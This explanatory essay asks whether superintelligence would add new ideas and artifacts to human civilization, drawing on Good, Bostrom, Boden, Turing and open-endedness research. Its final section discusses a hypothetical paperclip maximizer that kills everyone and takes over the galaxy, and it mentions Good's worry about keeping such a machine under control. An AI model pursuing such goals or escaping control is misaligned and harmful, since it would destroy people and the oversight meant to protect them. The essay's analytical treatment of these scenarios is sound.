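# Would superintelligence enrich human civilization with new ideas and artifacts?

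## The claim and the argument behind it

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every cognitive field. Nobody has built one yet. Most writing about the prospect concerns danger, jobs or economic growth. A smaller body of work bears on whether a civilization with a superintelligence would gain ideas and artifacts that it would otherwise lack. An idea here is a thought that people can pass on and reuse, such as a theorem or a musical style. An artifact is a made thing that people can inspect or use, such as a machine or a novel.

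Imagine two civilizations that each acquire a very capable machine. In the first, the efficient civilization, the machine does every existing job better than people did, from detecting illness to running trains and playing the piano. A century later people there are healthier and richer, but their libraries and concert programmes contain roughly what they did before. In the second, the inventive civilization, the machine does all this and also produces new sciences, new institutions for settling disputes or running cities, and new art forms that people first argue about and then adopt. Most people would probably rather live in the inventive civilization, but it is less obvious whether the efficient one has been upgraded at all.

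The efficient civilization is also harder to define than it looks. Proving theorems and writing songs are existing jobs, so a machine that did them better would produce new theorems and songs. The two cases differ only if nobody gives the machine such work, or if it just produces more of the kinds people already have.

### What counts as superintelligence

The modern discussion starts with the mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided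 it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good meant by that phrase that people could stop inventing while the machines carried on, though it is easy to misread as a forecast that invention itself would stop. Good (1962) had earlier expected medicine to make giant strides every month, and added that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". The hope for abundant new ideas is about as old as the worry about whether people would still be the ones having them.

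In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Later writers often repeat this definition, which itself answers part of the question. A superintelligence could produce new science, because a machine that outdid everyone at surgery and engineering but could never have a new scientific idea would not count as one.

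The stipulation concerns only what the intellect can do, and an intellect may leave an ability unused. Art is not on Bostrom's short list, though "practically every field" presumably includes it. Companies may also build systems that they call superintelligent but that don't meet the definition. The definition in Bostrom's later book, as *AI as IA* (2025) quotes it, does not mention creativity. It requires that an intellect greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

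Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They require a system to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Groups of that size are whole research fields, which exist to find new things, so this definition implicitly includes a good deal of scientific creation. They treat art differently, arguing that artists, audiences, critics and institutions together shape artistic value, and that a machine would need a grounded understanding of current human culture, as well as raw capability, to transform an art. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) credits them with identifying superintelligence with "super-creativity", but they pose the link as a question and suggest that creating whole new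 ways of thinking may turn out to be a requirement.

### Capability, output and richness

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing capability, output and cultural richness. Capability is how well a system achieves its goals or completes the tasks people set it. Output is what the system produces. Cultural richness is a property of a civilization, not a machine, and means the breadth, depth and quality of the ideas and artifacts that people can take part in and build on.

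A machine could be very capable without producing anything new. *The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes testing for superintelligence by checking whether a machine can reproduce celebrated human breakthroughs. A machine that rediscovered relativity from what physicists knew in 1900 would have shown enormous ability but added no new theory to physics, though the paper expects such a machine to have a lot to offer afterwards. Genewein and colleagues also point out that people who gave a superintelligence only mundane tasks might not even recognize it as one.

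AI could produce a lot without enriching civilization much. Genewein and colleagues mention, among recent feats of AI, a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. How much these manuscripts enrich mathematics depends on what mathematicians can read, use and extend.

### The "only if" claim

The claim, which has no canonical author, is that superintelligence is an upgrade for civilization only if it enlarges the stock of novel ideas and artifacts that civilization has and can draw on. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a superintelligence could enlarge the stock and still leave people worse off.

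"Enlarges" needs a baseline, because human culture grows anyway. Suppose that over some period people would have added H new items without the machine. With the machine they no longer make D of these, perhaps because nobody pays for them or sees the point. The machine contributes A items of its own. People also make F further items with the time and tools it gives them. The civilization then gains H − D + A + F items where it would have gained H, so the machine has enlarged the stock when

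A + F > D.

This count leaves out quality and variety, but it makes two possibilities clearer than the slogan does. A superintelligence could be enormously productive and still fail the condition if it discouraged enough human work. It could also meet the condition without creating anything itself. In the public letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg writes that 90% of people farmed to survive 200 years ago, and that people have used some of the productivity gained since then for science, creativity and culture. He expects superintelligence to speed up this kind of progress. If he is right, F might be large even where A is zero, and the efficient civilization would become inventive because its citizens used their spare time to create.

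The version of the claim worth arguing about is that superintelligence would add substantially to civilization's ideas and artifacts. Read literally, the claim would be true if a superintelligence contributed a single new lemma, and it is hard to imagine a machine that outdoes everyone at everything never producing one.

Several writers come close to making the claim. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argues that any superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, meaning roughly that it keeps producing artifacts that an observer finds both novel and learnable. The reason given is that individuals and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. But this thesis is about what superhuman intelligence is, while the "only if" claim is about what would make it worth having. If the paper is right,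 every superintelligence could meet the condition, so the claim would exclude much less than it appears to.

In *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Kanad Chakrabarti assumes that a world containing only computation for production, optimization or colonization would not be valuable, and proposes that art could make it more valuable. This is similar to the claim here, but Chakrabarti is thinking about a world without people, while the efficient civilization is full of people whose health and comfort presumably count for something. In a later letter quoted by PPC Land, Zuckerberg writes, "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence", which ranks invention above automation but leaves automation as a benefit.

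The claim probably appeals to people because abundance alone seems too little to look forward to. The literary scholar Ted Underwood (2025) quotes a hope he attributes to Sam Altman of OpenAI, that people a thousand years from now will hold jobs that look fake to us and feel important to them, and calls it an unappealing story. He may well be right, but an unappealing story can still describe an improvement. Vaccination programmes, for example, improve lives without being exciting to read about.

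### The optimistic argument

Many people who expect great things of superintelligence assume that cultural richness will come along with capability. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence would produce new ideas and artifacts.
2. These would be varied, and not endless versions of a few things.
3. They would enter human culture without displacing more than they add.
4. A civilization whose culture grew in this way would be better for it.

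Defenders of the claim have worked out the case for production most fully. In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom observed that all our inventions, philosophical ideas and scientific theories have come through the human intellect, and that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on how fast civilization develops. Greater intelligence should therefore produce more of them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop quickly any technology that people can now foresee, along with many that they cannot. His examples, which include molecular manufacturing, space travel and the elimination of ageing, are all technologies, so an optimist about culture has to extend the argument to new art forms and branches of philosophy without much help from him.

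Variety gets far less attention. The definitions above measure how far an intellect outdoes people, but an intellect could outdo them in every field in the same way. Bostrom notes that copying an artificial mind costs almost nothing, so a billion artificial minds might all be copies of one. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether societies of such systems would resemble huge collectives of near-identical members or markets of very diverse specialists, which would presumably produce very different literatures.

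In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. A medical breakthrough improves nobody's life if it cannot get through clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. Much of the relevant knowledge is also local and unwritten, which is why foreign delegations travelled to Ford's factories instead of working from blueprints. New things may therefore come into use much more slowly than a machine produces them. The same bottlenecks also keep people employed where judgment and practical know-how matter, which makes wholesale displacement less likely. Frey's cases are industrial, though. A poem or a proof needs no factory, so the bottlenecks would do less to slow either its spread or the displacement of people who do that work.

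The premises about production, variety and entry into human culture are mostly empirical, because people could check them with enough time and a working superintelligence. But checking them would also require judgments about which differences make two novels different in kind, and how to weigh a lost craft tradition against a thousand new proofs. The premise that such growth makes a civilization better is evaluative, so observing new theorems could not establish it, however many there were. The "only if" claim is also evaluative.

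Even if all four premises are true, they show only that superintelligence would make civilization better in one respect. Good's proviso about control still applies, as does Bostrom's warning about a "false utopia", a state that people today would judge desirable but in which humanity has irreversibly lost things essential to its flourishing.

The argument does not depend on the "only if" claim. Someone who thinks that ending malaria would be enough of an upgrade, whatever happened to the arts, rejects the claim but can still accept every premise of the argument and expect a cultural flowering as a further benefit. If the empirical premises proved false, she would be disappointed but could still consider superintelligence an upgrade. Someone who accepts the claim but doubts that a superintelligence would produce anything people could use has to conclude that it would be no upgrade, however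 much disease it cured.

### More than human?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to calling AI "superhuman." At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns of "superhuman" AI, how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman by solving problems faster. Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. Vallor answers that "superhuman" means human, but more so. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely, while nobody calls cheetahs superhuman for being fast. She thinks people misunderstand art when they treat making it as a search for the most efficient solution. Bengio responded to her question by asking whether she didn't think her brain was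 a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations.

Performance can include creation, which is the point that matters for culture and one that exchange passed over. People can be better or worse at conjecturing and composing, and Bostrom's 1998 definition included scientific creativity while deliberately leaving open whether the intellect was conscious. Genewein and colleagues quote Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He said afterwards that he had thought of it as a machine that calculated probabilities, but one move convinced him it was creative. They also list an AI-constructed proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force. Mathematicians can use the theorem whether or not the AI that proved it had any conscious experience. Vallor's description of ChatGPT and similar systems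 as "mindless mechanical remixers and regurgitators of culture" is now a poor description of what AI can produce.

Her objection is stronger against the later steps of the optimistic argument. Playing with one's child, another of her examples, leaves no artifact behind, and having a machine do it superbly on a parent's behalf would defeat the purpose. Some of what makes a culture rich is people doing things themselves, and a better performer can't add to that. Vallor doesn't think machines will inevitably displace such activities. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that cooking revived as a prized creative and social practice after the microwave arrived, and that the treadmill did not end outdoor running. But these are two anecdotes about household machines, neither of which could cook or run better than a person in any sense an enthusiast would care about, whereas a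 superintelligence by definition could.

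## What counts as a new idea or artifact

To count what a superintelligence adds to human culture, we first have to decide what qualifies as a new item. A chatbot can write a poem in a few seconds that nobody has written before, but so can a random number generator, if we define poetry loosely. Hardly anyone would say that the random poem enriches literature, but it is hard to explain why it doesn't without also ruling out a good deal of human work.

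### New to the maker and new in history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artifacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who comes up with it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl has been imaginative even though Shakespeare wrote the line first, but she has not added a new image to English literature.

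A machine that rediscovered relativity would be in the same position as the girl. Only historically new ideas add to a civilization's stock of ideas, except when an old idea has been lost. If the recipe for a kind of glass dies with the last person who knew it and a machine works it out again, the recipe is not new in history, but people can use it again.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploring means finding something that an existing style of thought already allowed. Some styles can be exhausted, as noughts and crosses was long ago, but poets will never run out of sonnets to write. Transforming changes the rules of the style, so that people can have ideas that the old rules made impossible. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the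 example of benzene. Chemists thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé then proposed that benzene was a ring, and chemists spent many years exploring the field that this opened up.

AI researchers still use these distinctions. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns them into three search operations for language models. Combination changes the source of a solution's structure, exploration changes the solution but keeps the rules, and transformation changes the rules about which solutions are allowed.

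Boden's distinction between combining, exploring and transforming also helps to tell an inventive civilization from an efficient one. The difference could be that machines in the inventive one also transform, rather than only combine and explore. Boden admits, though, that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred. Any rule change, however trivial, allows things that were impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

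Exploration can also produce first-rate work. According to Boden, historically creative artists and scientists mostly explore, and even Mozart spent most of his time exploring spaces that his rarer transformations had opened. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was also exploration, since it stayed within the rules of Go. An efficient civilization whose machines explored music as well as Mozart did would have a great deal of good music.

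Combining existing ideas is the easiest way to produce something new, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. A computer could put ideas side by side "till Kingdom come", as Boden writes, but a combination interests people only if they can link its parts. Sleep and knitting, for example, go together because both mend things. In 2009 she thought combination would be the hardest kind of creativity for AI, because machines lacked the cultural knowledge to tell an apt pairing from a silly one. Language models have since absorbed a great deal of that knowledge.

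### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. People have used the remark ever since to argue that machines can't create, and that whatever seems new in their output comes from the programmer.

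Even if the programmer deserves all the credit for a good song that a program writes, civilization still has one more good song. Only a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never get beyond what people already know, threatens the optimistic argument. Lovelace doesn't seem to have believed that. She expected the engine to work out results that were too laborious for people to reach, and thought that putting mathematics into a form the engine could use would give people new insight into the subject.

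The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the claim that a machine can never do anything "really new". He asked who could be certain that his own original work did not come from what he had been taught or from following well-known principles. He thought a better version of the claim was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated carelessly. A critic might say that the surprise came from Turing's own creative act and did the machine no credit. Turing answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when the surprise comes from a person or a book.

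Turing thought the objection rested on a false assumption that a mind that grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing where the rules lead. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. Boden later gave the example of AARON, a program that makes coloured pictures. Its author, Harold Cohen, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. Boden argues that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but that this can include things the programmer could not have told it to do.

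Delacroix (2021) finds it peculiar that Turing translated "originate" into "surprise", and she has a point. Dice surprise people without originating anything. The Manchester program's replies were also unpredictable, but they were worthless as ideas. Turing showed that people can't foresee everything their machines will do, but he didn't show that machines have ideas.

Near the end of the paper he came closer to the point. Most minds, he suggested, are like a pile of uranium below the critical size: an idea goes in, causes a disturbance and dies away. A few are "supercritical", and one idea presented to them may give rise to a whole theory. Turing gave no formula, but the analogy implies one. If each idea sets off r further ideas on average, then for r below 1 a single idea leads to

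1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

ideas in all, counting itself. With r = 0.5 that makes two, and with r = 0.9 it makes ten. At r = 1 or above the expected total has no limit. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical in this sense. Someone who expects a superintelligence to fill the libraries is in effect expecting that it can, and that the further ideas will be worth having.

### Novel and learnable

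Hughes and colleagues try to distinguish endless invention from mere endless output. In their definition, a *system* produces a sequence of *artifacts*, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such as aircraft designs, a laboratory's papers or successive strategies for a game. An *observer* who has seen the artifacts up to time t predicts a later one, X_T. The *loss*, ℓ(t, T), measures how bad that prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is the average loss over any randomness in the system.

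The system shows *novelty* if

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact. A still less predictable one will come later.

The system is *learnable* if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays fixed while the observer's knowledge grows, and the artifact must become easier to predict as the observer sees a longer history. A system is open-ended for that observer if it satisfies both inequalities.

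A simple loss function that satisfies both conditions is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. An observer who has seen ten artifacts has a loss of 5 on the fifteenth and 90 on the hundredth, so later artifacts are harder. After the observer has seen ninety artifacts, the loss on the hundredth drops to 10. The next artifact always has a loss of 1, so it is always new to the observer but never too hard to follow. Similarly, someone who knows only Newtonian physics would find quantum mechanics harder to learn than Maxwell's equations, but learning Maxwell's equations first would make quantum mechanics easier.

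Two television sets show why Hughes and colleagues require both novelty and learnability. The first shows random static. At first the viewer learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, but after that there is nothing more to learn. Tomorrow's static is no harder to predict than today's, so the set fails the novelty condition. The individual dots remain unpredictable forever, but the definition rightly doesn't count that as novelty. The second set keeps switching to a channel chosen at random. Each switch may bring something the viewer has never seen, but the old channels give no clue to the next one. A longer history therefore doesn't help the viewer predict it, and the set fails the learnability condition.

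Whether something counts as new depends on the observer as much as on the system that produces it. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft while a mouse, a student of aerospace engineering and a superintelligent alien watch. The designs are new to the mouse, but it can't learn the principles behind them. The alien can understand every design but already knows enough to expect it. The designs are both novel and learnable only for the student. The student is the relevant observer in most of what follows, because a civilization's stock of ideas and artifacts consists of what its people can draw on.

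The observer also chooses the loss, which determines which features matter. A research student reading a paper ignores the font and studies the method. This is sensible, but much of the difficulty lies in choosing the features, which the mathematics doesn't address. The inequalities also set no minimum for how much the loss must rise. Losses of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep rising forever, though each new artifact is soon hardly more surprising than the last.

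They also contain no term for value. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) compares research on creativity with research on artificial life, where the idea of open-endedness arose. The standard definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty, while several accounts of open-endedness require only novelty. A system that produced ever more ingenious computer viruses could be open-ended, and security researchers would learn from each one.

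### Does superhuman ability require endless novelty?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a machine that outperforms every person at a wide range of tasks must be open-ended, because human knowledge itself grows through open-ended invention. They add that no fixed collection of human data is likely to be enough to produce such a system, because cultures seldom record how they made their discoveries. The system would have to form hypotheses, test them against evidence and build on the results, as scientists do.

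This last part is plausible as an account of how to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't follow that the finished system must keep inventing, as their own example of AlphaGo shows. The artifacts in that example are the successive strategies AlphaGo produced during training. Expert players found these novel and could learn from them, so to them the training run was open-ended. Once training stops, the final program still beats every human player but produces no further strategies.

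One could object that Go is a closed game and that general superhuman ability is different. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, help show when it would be. They study "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. They ask how much information about the environment the agent needs to reach each level of average reward. If that amount can keep growing in proportion to time, they call the environment open-ended.

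An agent choosing among a finite row of slot machines can learn only a limited amount of useful information. With 1,024 machines, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the best one, so no level of performance needs more than ten bits. Once the agent has found that machine, it can play perfectly forever without learning anything more. Even with an infinite row, doubling the playing time adds at most one bit if the machines are independent of one another.

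Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment where the agent never runs out of useful things to learn, which they call insatiable. The agent faces an endless list of switches and may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch changes the reward by an unknown amount. The average switch lowers the reward, but about 16% raise it, so there is always another good one to find. The same holds when the reward has a fixed maximum, so endless learning doesn't require rewards that grow without limit.

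So whether excellent performance requires endless discovery depends on the task. Noughts and crosses is like the finite row, while mathematics looks more like the endless list of switches, since each theorem raises further questions and nobody expects them to stop. But the paper proves nothing about mathematics or any other human field, and the analogy could fail. Zhu and Van Roy also object that an agent could meet the definition by endlessly producing novel and learnable behaviour without learning anything that improves its performance.

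Hughes and colleagues could have given a better argument for their conclusion. People's tasks include inventing things, and people keep raising the standard. A machine that outdid every mathematician in 2030 and then stopped improving might no longer outdo them in 2130. To stay superhuman, it would have to keep up with what people learned. But this argument holds only while people keep inventing. If they left mathematics to the machine, it could remain the world's best mathematician without proving anything new.

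Hughes and colleagues accept that a system stays open-ended only as long as it can "educate" its observers. A machine whose every theorem was beyond human understanding could therefore easily be superhuman without being open-ended for people.

Probably no machine can produce new ideas endlessly. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that a system can keep getting better at predicting and compressing what it observes within a fixed language, yet be unable to build a new language with distinctions the old one lacked. This is close to Boden's difference between exploring and transforming. The paper adds that every physical system is finite, so no single one can be an unlimited source of novelty. Hughes and colleagues allow for such limits by defining open-endedness over a stated period. Most people would be satisfied with a superintelligence that kept producing new ideas for ten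 thousand years. AdA, an agent that learned to play in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, began to run out of novelty after about a month of training.

Hughes and colleagues are therefore right that a system that can do everything people can do, only better, would be able to produce novelty for a very long time in any sufficiently rich field. But their definition concerns the artifacts a system actually produces, so being able to produce novelty is not enough to meet it.

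### Ten thousand songs

Counting items can mislead even when everyone agrees that they are new. Suppose a culture has 1,000 songs, 100 in each of ten styles, and a machine writes 9,000 more, all in one of those styles. The culture now has ten times as many songs, and no style has fewer than before.

Ecologists have a standard way of describing what changed. Lou Jost, in *Entropy and diversity* (2006), starts from Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain someone would be about the kind of an item picked at random. Entropy is an awkward measure of variety. A forest with eight equally common species has an entropy of 3 bits and one with sixteen has 4, although most people would call the forest with sixteen species twice as diverse. Jost therefore converts entropy into an effective number, the number of equally common kinds that would give the same entropy. If pᵢ is the share of kind i,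 then

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This gives 8 and 16 for the two forests. For the original songs every share is 0.1, and the effective number is 10. After the machine has finished, one style holds 9,100 of the 10,000 songs, a share of 0.91, and each of the other nine has a share of 0.01. The entropy is

−0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.500,

and exp(0.500) is about 1.65. By this measure the collection is less varied than one with two equally common styles.

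Jost's general formula has a setting, the order, that controls how much weight common kinds receive. Order 0 just counts the kinds. Order 1, the calculation above, weighs each kind by its share. Order 2 gives extra weight to common kinds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Styles (order 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Effective number (order 1) | 10 | 1.65 |
| Effective number (order 2) | 10 | 1.21 |

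We can't tell from the effective number alone whether the culture became richer. Deleting the 9,000 new songs would raise that number from 1.65 back to 10, and nobody would call that an enrichment. Someone who loves one of the nine small styles still has the same songs, and fans of the big style have many more, some of them presumably good. If people can find what they want, the culture has probably gained a little.

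But people often meet songs by chance. In the old collection, nine out of ten songs picked at random came from outside the style that later grew. Now fewer than one in ten do. If young musicians learn from whatever they happen to hear, the small styles may slowly die out even though nobody has deleted a song. That would be a real loss, and the effective number gives early warning of it, but the count of songs does not. Researchers have studied AI-written text to measure whether AI is making culture more alike.

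The result also depends heavily on what counts as a style. Suppose critics decide that the 9,100 songs really belong to 91 different styles, with 100 songs in each. Together with the other nine, that makes 100 equally common styles, and the effective number rises from 1.65 to 100 even though the songs are the same. Both classifications can be reasonable. Most heavy metal sounds the same to outsiders, for example, but its fans can name dozens of varieties.

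Neither the count nor the effective number shows whether anyone builds on the new work. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents that made written artifacts and could build on one another's. Under two conditions, including one called Abundance, the agents produced highly novel artifacts at a higher rate. But these artifacts scored only 0.63 and 0.60 for complexity, compared with 0.73 under a condition designed to be creative, and the novelty reflected noisier writing that did not accumulate. The complexity score is based on textual features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, so it is a poor guide to the quality of ideas. The lack of accumulation matters more, because culture grows when people or machines use one artifact to make the next.

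### Every possible book, and one proof

A machine that printed every possible book of a million characters, using an alphabet of thirty symbols, would produce 30^1,000,000 books, far more than the universe could hold. They would include a cure for every curable disease and a better novel than anyone has written. If the stock of ideas were just a collection of texts, no author could add a book of that length to it once the machine had finished.

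A library of every possible million-character book would make almost nobody better off. To find a good novel in it, a reader would need the novel's shelf mark, and with that many books a typical shelf mark would be about a million characters long. Finding the novel would take as much information as writing it. A civilization's stock of ideas and artifacts therefore includes only those that people can draw on.

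Formal measures of information work badly here. As *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) points out, Shannon entropy ranks pure noise as the most informative, which would make gibberish the most valuable part of the library. Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a given text, also fails, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. A few lines of code would print the entire library, so by that measure the whole collection contains almost no information. The effective number doesn't help either, because if every book counts as its own kind, the library is the most varied collection of such books possible.

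Hughes and colleagues' definition handles this case better because it excludes the volumes. If they arrive in random order, they are like television static, and after a while a reader learns nothing from another page, while in alphabetical order every volume soon becomes predictable. Boden's account also excludes them, since the machine has combined elements without finding a link between any of them.

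The library contains more than any culture could use, whereas a proof of an old conjecture is one short document, and its conclusion is a sentence that mathematicians have known for perhaps a century. The proof still gives them something they lacked, because they do not see all the consequences of their axioms. Turing called it a fallacy to assume that they do. In a sense the result was there all along, since it follows from axioms they had already accepted, and the unlimited observer of Kolmogorov's measure could find the proof without effort.

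How surprising the proof is depends on what the observer was trying to predict. Suppose a mathematician was already 99% sure that the conjecture was true. Learning that it is true carries about 0.014 bits of surprise, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. If she was trying to predict the argument, every page may surprise her. Mathematicians usually want the argument, because they can use its methods elsewhere. In Boden's terms, the proof is historically creative, and it is also transformational if it introduces a way of thinking that was previously impossible within the field.

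Yet a single proof can't be open-ended, because the definition from Hughes and colleagues applies to sequences. Soros and colleagues ask whether researchers would still call a system creative if it quickly exhausted its potential to make new and valuable things. For a civilization's stock of ideas and artifacts, the answer seems to be yes. If a machine proved one famous conjecture and then produced nothing else, it wouldn't meet the definition, but mathematicians would still have the proof.

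## Whether a goal-directed mind would create more than its goals require

A machine might stop after one famous proof because it lacked the ability to do more, or because it had no reason to continue. A superintelligence would have that ability by definition, so how much it created would depend largely on what it was trying to do.

### Knowledge as a means

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that a brilliant mind need not have a brilliant person's interests, though people tend to assume it would. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). A superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi.

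Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which makes the thesis easier to accept. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people are likely to build.

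If the thesis is right, nobody can assume that a superintelligence will have scientific curiosity or "a taste for refined culture", two of Bostrom's examples. The machine that calculates pi would still discover a great deal, because it would need faster computers, more energy to run them and eventually spacecraft to fetch materials. Bostrom expects machines with very different final goals to seek knowledge and better technology, since these help with almost any goal. But such a machine would seek knowledge only as a means to its final goal.

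The standard measure of that use in decision theory is the value of information, which is the expected result of the best decision made with the information minus the expected result of the best decision made without it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has an old process that yields 100 tonnes a day and a new one that will yield either 160 or 60, with equal chances. Without more information it picks the new process, which averages 110. A test that revealed the yield in advance would let it pick the better process each time, for an average of (160 + 100)/2 = 130, so the test is worth 20 tonnes a day. If the new process could yield only 90 or 60, the test would be worth nothing, however interesting the chemistry, because the machine would use the old process either way.

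A goal-directed mind stops pursuing a question once no answer could change what it does. Bostrom illustrates this with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain. He notes that measuring the value of information this way assumes that knowledge has no value for its own sake. A mind that valued knowledge for its own sake might pursue the question anyway.

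### Physics and music

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander tells two stories about AI taking over the galaxy. In the optimistic story, robots that broadly resemble people but are smarter spread through the galaxy together with cyborgs. They have political squabbles, philosophical questions and monuments to the great robots of the past. They also make art, though it would mean as little to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman. In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, kills everyone and converts the galaxy into paperclips. It does research only to improve its paperclip-making technology. It makes no art, and it erases all records of human history because they contain atoms it can use. Alexander expects the default outcome to lie somewhere between the two.

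The paperclip maximizer could be as intelligent as the robots and might have better technology. Alexander explains the difference by dividing intellectual pursuits into those that arise from any goal and those that may not. Even a paperclip maximizer would study physics. But art may come mostly from signaling, roughly the urge to show other people one's skill and taste, and an AI that was not one individual among many might have nobody to impress. Alexander suspects that music is a spandrel, a by-product of how the human brain is built. An AI ruthlessly optimized for a single goal might have neither art nor music.

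Alexander offers these explanations of where art comes from as guesses. If art comes from signaling, a society of rival AIs might have its own reasons to show off. Bostrom points out that an agent might even change its final goals if others could see them and would trust it more as a result. But AIs that could read one another's goals directly would have little need to signal them through art.

A paperclip maximizer would need correct predictions in physics, but it would have no reason to write a textbook. Its discoveries would stay in its own memory, where people couldn't use them. Even the robots' culture might be no use to people, since people couldn't understand it. Alexander asks whether the galaxy would contain anything worthwhile, but it could contain a great deal that is worthwhile without enriching human civilization.

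### A future without boredom

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a future could lose nearly all its value just because it lacked something as ordinary as boredom. As he observes in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), human boredom is selective. People don't tire of breathing or thinking, but they do tire of playing the same level of a video game, even if the colours change slightly. They want a steady supply of things that teach them something. Evolution probably gave our ancestors this taste because it made them explore. People now seek novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex even when using birth control.

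Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent need not get bored. Every such agent has to balance exploring new options against exploiting the best one it knows, but boredom is only one way of exploring, and an inefficient one. A paperclip maximizer would put some of its resources into looking for better methods, use the best method found so far, and search less as improvements became rarer. Aliens who lacked our taste for novelty might spend the rest of time on the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had discovered. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom and replays one highly optimized experience forever.

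Whether a mind would do this depends on the form of its goal. Suppose it wants the largest possible total of

v(x₁) + v(x₂) + v(x₃) + …,

where xₜ is its experience at time t and v is how good that experience is, regardless of what came before. Then once it has found the best experience, it should choose that one every time. Now suppose that each repeat of an experience is worth half as much as the time before. If the two best experiences are worth 10 and 8, then after having each of them once the mind can get only 5 or 4 by repeating them, and a new experience worth 6 is better. Greater intelligence would not move a mind from the first goal to the second. It would only make the mind better at pursuing whichever goal it had.

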